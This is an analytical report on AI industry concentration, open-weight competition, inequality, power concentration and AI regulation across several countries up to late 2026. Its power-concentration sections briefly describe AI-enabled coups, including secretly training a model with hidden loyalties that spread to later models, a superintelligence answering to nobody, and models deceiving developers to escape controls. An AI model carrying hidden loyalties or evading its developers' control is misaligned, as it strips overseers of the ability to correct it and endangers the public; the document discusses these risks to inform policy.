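The exclusive arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI ended. By November 2025 OpenAI had signed large contracts with Amazon and Oracle, and Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic. The laboratories now depend less on a single supplier. But a few suppliers own parts of several competing laboratories and earn money whichever laboratory wins.

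### How far behind open-weight models are

A company can download an open-weight model and build a competing product on it, but nobody could do that with Facebook's network of friends. When the weights of Meta's Llama leaked in March 2023, programmers produced a series of improved versions within a month. By the end of that year, 30 percent of the language models that start-ups and universities had released were based on Llama or its direct descendants.

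Raschka measures how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Earlier models show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days.

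The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Tests that developers can see in advance may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Laboratories also have unreleased models, so open models trail the laboratories' best work by more than any of these figures.

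Korinek and Vipra worry about a feedback loop that platforms never had, in which a laboratory with better AI uses it to build the next model faster and pulls further ahead. The gaps Raschka measured show no sign of this so far, at least among publicly available models.

Open models cost less as well. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model scores three points below the best closed one on a widely used index and costs 60 percent as much. Tech Policy Press reports from Mozilla's figures that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but bring in only about 4 percent of the money. Closed models therefore bring in about 12 times as much per unit of work. So open models keep prices down for routine tasks, while customers with harder problems still pay a lot for closed models that are a few months ahead.

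This source of competition also depends on a few wealthy companies that could stop publishing their weights. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for an open market might be a "rogue" technology giant that gave models away to hurt its rivals. They had Meta in mind, though its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Amazon now has a similar motive, because customers who run a free model still need to rent computers. The Chinese platforms Alibaba and Tencent are investors in Moonshot, which makes Kimi.

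### What the price war means

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices for businesses by about half in the autumn of 2026, according to *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), SnipVote's summary of a TechCrunch story. Anthropic disclosed that price cuts had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. Businesses kept using more AI, but Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that their spending rose by only 1.65 percent in October. A month earlier, he had written in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026) that cheaper models threatened both companies' revenue growth.

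Although price cuts like these are good evidence of competition today, they are a poor basis for predicting whether it will last. Korinek and Vipra note that many platform markets also began with years of fierce rivalry and heavy losses. Companies accepted the losses because each hoped to outlast the others, and one or a few became dominant when funding ran out. AI companies may be making the same bet, but it is riskier for them. A survivor that raised its prices would have to compete with open-weight models a few months behind its own, and customers have already shown that they will switch.

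*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines what would happen if the bet paid off. Suppose a business pays workers $100 for a task that AI can do for $10. If AI companies compete, the price falls towards $10. The workers lose the task, but the business can sell its product for much less. A monopolist could charge $99, and the business would still replace the workers, but its customers would save at most $1. In the paper's main model, a monopolist typically sets its price near the cost of the workers it replaces, so displaced workers can suffer both lower wages and high prices. The model assumes that AI comes from abroad and the profits leave the country, an assumption that fits most countries better than it fits the United States.

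Even if the laboratories keep competing, much of their revenue goes to chipmakers and cloud companies. In 2024 many observers believed that the prices of leading models barely covered the cost of running them, and most of that cost goes to chips and computing. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore lower prices for customers and still make Nvidia and the cloud companies richer.

Google is the only company with a strong position in every layer. It designs chips, rents out computers, trains frontier models and can put them in front of billions of people. Its parent company made a profit of $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so it can survive a long price war, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors. But Google already had most of these advantages in 2022, and its researchers had invented the design behind today's language models, yet ChatGPT still has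 more than twice Gemini's web traffic.

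## Whether advanced AI could create larger inequalities than platforms did

Google and Facebook made their founders rich by selling people's attention to advertisers, and most workers kept their jobs. AI companies are selling software that can do some of those jobs. Most people live mainly on wages, while the rich receive most of the income from capital, such as profits, interest and rent. If AI shifts income from wages to capital, inequality will rise even if nobody's share of the capital changes.

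Suppose the richest tenth of households receive 30 percent of labour income and 70 percent of capital income. If labour's share of all income is 60 percent, the top tenth receive

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46 percent of all income.

If labour's share falls to 40 percent, they receive

0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54 percent.

Other people could still be better off. Their combined share falls from 54 to 46 percent, so as a group they gain if total income grows by more than 17 percent. Families with no savings need much faster growth to gain, because total wages rise only if total income grows by more than half.

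### When machines can do the work

The fear that machines will enrich their owners at workers' expense is about two centuries old. Paul Krugman recalls that the economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery, and wrote in 1821 that replacing human labour with machines was "often very injurious" to workers. But wages in industrial countries rose enormously after that, because machines still needed people to run them.

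In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, economist Philip Trammell and technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI could end this pattern. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when people accumulate hammers but the number of hands stays the same, each extra hammer is worth less and each hand is worth more, so wages rise and counteract the growth in inequality.

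Economists describe how easily capital can replace labour with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. In the standard formula,

capital income ÷ labour income = A × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where A depends on technology. Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income and capital per worker then quadruples. If σ is 0.5, capital's share drops to 14 percent, because there are too few workers to make good use of the new machines. If σ is 2, the share rises to 57 percent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has not been a good replacement for labour in the United States. They expect advanced AI and robots to raise σ until people are no longer needed for production and almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

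Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If wages disappeared and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. But poorer Americans' wealth is largely in their homes, which would gain little from automation, and the Gini coefficient for shares in listed companies is above 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income figure could reach 0.95, even if rich and poor people saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest figure on record for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

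Ordinary investors also have trouble buying shares in young AI companies. Private firms, which are open mainly to large investors, grew from 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent. Anthropic plans to list its shares, which will let the public buy in, but only after years in which private investors took most of the gains.

Poor countries could lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines and know-how that make their plentiful workers more productive. If machines no longer need workers, a large workforce is not much of an advantage. Platforms did not take away this way of catching up, and the survey evidence suggests that the benefits of free online services were largest, relative to income, in poorer countries.

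### Objections from economists

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100 percent. That would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task, or capital that keeps growing faster than labour without limit. Investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers depreciation and the reward they want for waiting. If they want 5 percent a year and a machine loses 10 percent of its value annually, it has to earn 15 percent. If AI improves so quickly that last year's chips lose 30 percent, the chips have to earn 35 percent. Rapid progress therefore raises the return investors need from AI, even as it makes AI better at replacing workers.

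Albrecht concedes that robots that build other robots would weaken this limit by making worn-out machines cheaper to replace. He thinks capital's share could plausibly stop at 50, 60 or 70 percent. At 70 percent, the top tenth in the example would still receive 58 percent of all income, so his objection counts more against Trammell and Patel's extreme outcome than against their general worry. Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital, which Albrecht thinks would hurt workers as long as labour still matters.

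The economist Garett Jones takes the same kind of reasoning to the opposite extreme. In a thought experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), capital becomes so abundant that it has no price, like air, and its owners earn nothing. Investors would probably stop building machines long before that. But Jones is right that owning something productive doesn't guarantee a high income if everyone else can make more of it. Competition between AI companies could pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices, while owners of things that stay scarce, such as land and energy, could do well.

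### The "intelligence curse"

In essays from 2025 that compare AI with oil, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that people who lose their wages to AI would also lose political influence. A government funded by taxes on workers has a financial reason to pay for schools, roads and hospitals, because healthy and educated workers produce more. Oil revenue weakens that reason, and many oil-rich countries neglect their people, a problem economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect an "intelligence curse" if governments and companies come to earn their money from AI, because they would no longer gain by investing in people.

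Oil has affected countries differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept most of the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

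Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse, but fear that few countries have them. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work but do vote. This is evidence that people can keep political influence without producing anything, but these democracies still depend on other people's work, and nobody has seen one that needs hardly anyone's labour.

### What has happened to jobs so far

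The labour market has so far changed much less than these arguments predict it will. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no general rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but some signs that companies were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs.

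These findings are consistent with AI taking over some of the tasks that companies used to give to beginners, but they are far from showing a fall in labour's share of income from 60 to 40 percent.

### Seizing power without other people's help

The owner of a social network can promote a candidate but can't make soldiers or officials obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could replace soldiers and officials with systems that do obey. Anyone who has seized a country has needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. Mubarak fell in 2011 after the Egyptian army said it would not use force against the protesters.

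Large conspiracies are also hard to keep secret. If a plot needs 100 officers and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is 13 percent. If AI systems could do the work of 95 of those officers, the chance would be 90 percent.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that follow orders without the doubts a person might have. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the hidden loyalty could spread to later models, including those that armies and agencies use. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

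Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, considers a company or country that grows so fast that it becomes richer than everyone else combined. Suppose a company produces 1 percent of the world's output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent a year. After ten years, the company would produce almost nine-tenths of the world's output. 80,000 Hours calls this route speculative, since the company would have to keep its lead the whole time and governments could tax it, copy it or take it over.

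80,000 Hours also gives reasons to doubt the broader argument. AI may never become that capable, or may not speed up its own development enough for one company to get far ahead. So far, open-weight models have stayed only months behind the best public models. Most powerful people would lose if a rival took everything, so they have a strong reason to prevent it. Anyone plotting to seize a country with AI would also have to trust the AI, because one capable of doing that might keep control for itself.

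*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated influence alone does not establish a catastrophe, and that spreading powerful AI widely isn't automatically safe either. A complete argument would have to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Davidson and his co-authors offer such an explanation, claiming that AI removes the need for people who might refuse to cooperate. Their explanation depends on armies and governments trusting AI with much of their work, which they do not yet do.

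Komaitis (2026) argues in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* that AI is centralised by design. The early internet let anyone publish or build without permission, and its open protocols still let people create alternatives to the big platforms. The most capable AI systems depend on private data and expensive computers that the public can't inspect or copy. He puts the chance that AI will do more to help democracy than to threaten it at "effectively zero", which is much too confident. He treats open-source models as exceptions, but open models already do about a third of the world's AI work by Mozilla's figures, and people can run many of them without a company's permission.

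### Who controls the AI companies

Founders of large technology companies often keep control after selling most of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's shares but has about 61 percent of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

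Anthropic's October 2026 filing goes further in separating ownership from control. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. That share brings no income, and issuing more stock can't dilute its vote. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together these make up roughly a tenth of the company. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, puts the stake of chief executive Dario Amodei at about 2 percent. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing the controlling vote. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

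The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its current members include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the trustees elect their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that before the listing the trust's majority meant four of seven seats, one of which was vacant. Splitting control between founders and trustees makes it harder for one person to dominate Anthropic than Meta, but the public has little say over either group. Anthropic tells investors in its filing that their votes will generally not affect the outcome.

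Employees can have more influence than these rules suggest. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within five days of dismissing him. If AI did most of the research, staff would lose much of this leverage, and the formal rules would matter more.

### What governments can make the companies do

A government can also use its hold over AI companies to increase its own power. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice, though President Trump's executive order had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing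 requirement. The administration has not published that framework, so outsiders do not know exactly which models it covers. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and judicial review.

The government withdrew Anthropic's models far more quickly than American courts have dealt with Google or Meta. AI companies may therefore be less able than the platforms to defy a determined government, which is reassuring only if the government is accountable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that voters control governments by threatening to remove them, while governments can control voters by restricting what they do. Officials with better AI than the public could become better at restricting voters, while voters gained no new power over them.

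### What only the developers know

AI companies learn a lot about their users from conversations, as platforms do from clicks. They can also keep their best systems to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it only to selected organisations. Releasing it to everyone would have helped criminals as well as defenders. But a company can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one, and the public can't judge how large that advantage is.

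The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing, and how people use their models and what effects this has. The researchers had changed some questions and added new companies, so the fall does not show that every company became more secretive.

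Outside researchers also have fewer resources than the companies they study. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in 2023 that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that companies' share of the computing power in known AI supercomputers rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of research, links the rising cost of computing to the shrinking role of universities and small organisations in frontier AI.

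AI is easier to study than social media in one respect, because anyone can ask a public chatbot thousands of questions and compare its answers, or experiment on an open-weight model without asking its developer. But outsiders can't study a secret model this way, or see how millions of people use a public one. 80,000 Hours worries that people will come to depend on AI to make sense of the world, and that its advice may subtly favour the companies that built it, whether or not anyone intended this.

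### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The experts answered anonymously, saw each other's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

The experts gave "power centralization" an average 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as before, and 11 percent with practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Only five risks stayed above 10 percent with such efforts, including "inequality and unemployment," also at 11 percent. When each expert chose three top concerns, 23.5 percent included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

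The threshold for catastrophe was lower than the word suggests. An outcome would count if it caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than half of Mark Zuckerberg's fortune in 2025. The definition of power centralization also combined control over AI with unfair distribution of its benefits, so the 18 percent figure does not separate power from wealth. Experts disagreed widely about this risk, since there are no past cases to count. Some had volunteered for the study, and volunteers may be more worried than most. Saeri and colleagues also note that experts in a field often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

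Most of the experts thought that users and the general public were highly vulnerable, and that developers and governments were mainly responsible for acting. One expert drew "a direct analogy to social media", where individuals share misinformation but platforms are the best place to intervene. Overall, the experts considered companies that supply computing and data the least vulnerable.

### The danger that nobody stays in control

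People who fear that humans will lose control of AI often think the comparison with platforms understates the danger. Google gained a lot of power, but people there still ran the search engine, and a court could order them to change it. Leahy and Alfour told the Canadian committee that a superintelligent system might answer to nobody. In that case, it would matter little how many companies had built it or how fairly they had planned to share the profits.

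The comparison could also lead governments to choose the wrong remedy. Suppose a government split the leading AI laboratory into five companies to reduce its power. Each would have a new reason to skip safety tests, because a competitor might release a model first. Giving everyone the weights of a dangerous model would spread power more widely, but nobody could recall the copies. If loss of control is the main risk, it may be better to have a few closely supervised developers, or to stop everyone from building the most dangerous systems.

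80,000 Hours accepts that a single developer would face less pressure to cut corners, but warns that the struggle to become that developer could make companies and countries take larger risks. It also lists measures that would help with both dangers, such as independent audits that check whether anyone has given a model hidden goals. Such an audit could catch a chief executive's secret instructions as well as goals the model developed by accident.

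### Expertise for people who had none

Others think the comparison is too gloomy, because AI gives ordinary people expertise they used to have to pay for. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to explain a lease, and a small business can get help with accounts or software. The economist David Autor has argued that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting people with less training do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and programmers.

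Some experiments support this. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant solved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled improved by about 30 percent, while the best hardly gained. In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, ChatGPT helped weaker writers most, which narrowed the gap between them and stronger writers.

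Access to the same AI does not always have this effect. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser through WhatsApp. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems and may have been less able to tell which advice to follow. Support workers had a narrower task and could quickly see whether they had solved a customer's problem.

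The hopeful results also come from jobs where people still do part of the work. An AI assistant that lets a beginner answer customers as well as an expert would makes the beginner more valuable. Once the assistant can answer customers alone, the employer needs neither the beginner nor the expert, and the savings go to the company's owners or customers.

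## What lawmakers have said and done with the lesson

On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a US Senate hearing on AI by playing a recording in a clone of his own voice, which warned of "the deepening of societal inequalities". Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, had written the words. Speaking for himself, Blumenthal then said that Congress had faced the same choice with social media as it now faced with AI, and that "We failed to seize that moment", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

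He listed predators, toxic content and dangers to children as the results, but not the size and wealth of the platforms. He wanted AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and let independent researchers examine them. He also wanted to ban some extreme uses and make companies liable for harm. He called Section 230 a mistake that Congress should not repeat. His Republican partner, Josh Hawley, came closer to the argument about concentration when he hoped that AI would serve the liberty of the American people and "not the power of the few".

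Three years later, on 15 July 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, drew a similar lesson in *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026). He recalled that critics had called his ban on social media for under-16s too late and too hard to implement. He asked his audience to imagine the difference if the world had acted a decade earlier, and said Australia had the chance to act early on AI. He also argued that because AI companies need land, water and power for their data centres, a country can set terms before they build but will struggle to renegotiate afterwards.

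Albanese warned against leaving Australia's security to "the control of foreign monopolies", but the mandatory standards he announced would instead make large data centres pay for new power supplies and give artists and journalists control over the use of their work in training AI. He plans to introduce the legislation in early 2027.

### What Congress passed

Blumenthal repeated the comparison at a later hearing, saying that the mistake with social media had been "to delay and disregard the danger", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He and Hawley also introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection for what their models produce. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote, but Ted Cruz objected, and a single objection is enough to block such a request.

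In September 2026, the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Congress has legislated on one harm that AI makes worse. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. A broader bill on children and social media, the Kids Online Safety Act, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot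 Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had failed on social media and was still failing.

### What the states passed

State legislatures acted sooner. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made AI companies liable if their models caused serious harm. Technology companies fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it overreached and applied strict standards to basic functions. He then commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency and whistleblower protections. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* traces the next bill, SB 53, to those recommendations.

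California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they can't punish employees who report catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion.

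New York weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut that maximum to $1 million. The act still requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

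The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as a general shift in state bills from liability towards transparency after SB 1047. Blumenthal had called liability potentially "the most powerful tool of all", so the states enacted what he considered the less important part of his programme. However, transparency rules impose little burden and can be adopted early, which suits uncertain risks.

States have gone further to protect children from chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. They must also keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors and remind those minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children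 from many companion chatbots. In Congress, Senator Schiff and the Republican John Curtis proposed national rules on chatbot design and parental settings (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026).

### The fight over preemption

Opponents of these laws have tried to override them with federal law, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate rules keep general policy out of budget bills, so Cruz's Commerce Committee rewrote the measure. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains that, under the new version, states would have to comply with the ban on enforcement if they wanted money from a federal broadband programme.

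On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Fewer senators wanted state AI laws than the margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who cared about state protections for children and musicians, had negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it. But opposition outside the Senate was broad. A poll reported in *AISN #57* found that Republican voters opposed the moratorium by 50 percent to 30 percent, and 260 state legislators from both parties had written to Congress to oppose it.

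President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered too onerous. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has opposed each of these moves. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order directs federal officials, so to overturn a state law the administration still has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

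Congress has since considered preempting state laws in exchange for national standards. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have overridden state laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but concluded that its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

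A national standard is hard to compare with the state laws it would replace. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft was broader than the state laws in counting some safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, which the state laws include.

The industry's main argument is that fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, makes this argument, but that technology companies have lost the fight in the Senate and in Connecticut. The argument is fairly weak for frontier models, because California and New York put their main duties on very large companies, and New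 York copied much of California's wording. It is stronger for state laws on chatbots or hiring software, which can apply to companies with only a few employees.

### The federal proposals in December 2026

The three main AI proposals now before Congress would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a remarkable shift.

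Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would have set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version, which no longer has Obernolte's name on it, relies on independent organisations to check the companies and contains no binding federal safety standards.

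Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It also uses independent organisations, but would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Three months earlier, Schiff had said that regulation should not "lock in monopolies". The approval requirement could do that if it cost small developers as much as large ones, so the bill's effect on competition would depend heavily on which models it covered.

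The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, is the strictest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Regulators could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other rules would start after 18 months, or about the end of 2028 if Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027.

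Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto what they pass. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that he "remains opposed to regulation".

The Trump administration has preferred agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new name does not mean that the models surpass humans at everything. Technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026). Vice President Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order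 and industry accord*, 2026).

This resembles the Clinton administration's approach to online privacy in 1997, but the government is applying more pressure. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In August, after the government had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, five Democratic senators complained that the standards for such decisions were opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Without a law, the next president could drop all of this, and companies can't easily tell in advance what will satisfy the current one.

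### The European Union

The EU acted earliest. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and designed it around particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. It had not foreseen generative models, which became the most important AI products. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU then "scrambled to modify" the act to cover them. Acting early did give Europe a law that American legislators still lack.

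The EU's final AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses, including AI that exploits children's vulnerability. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

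The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI inside products such as lifts and toys have been postponed to August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, which was a good reason for some delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also called for a two-year pause, so the pressure for delay did not come only from American platforms. The Commission also withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

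### The United Kingdom

Britain was late to regulate social media, and its law then took years to pass and take effect. The government proposed rules for online harms in April 2019, parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and platforms had to start protecting children under it in July 2025. The act requires platforms to assess risks, remove illegal content and check users' ages before showing pornography or material that encourages suicide.

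The act partly covers AI. In January 2026 people were using X's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The regulator, Ofcom, could investigate X for letting the images spread, but said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created them, because the act does not cover every kind of chatbot. The government promised to close that gap.

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, but companies choose whether to give it access. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Britain will promote it as president of the G20 in 2027. Burnham indicated that a domestic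 AI bill should wait for international principles. Other governments might be slow to agree to them, and Britain could require independent checks of models sold in Britain without waiting.

### Australia's ban and its results

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. Services such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they don't take reasonable steps to keep children off, but children and parents face no penalty.

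In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The country has about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so that is nearly two accounts per child, and many were probably duplicates or no longer in use. In a survey that the online safety regulator published in March, about seven in ten parents whose children had used Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the ban said the children still had accounts. The regulator began investigating whether five of the largest services were breaking the law.

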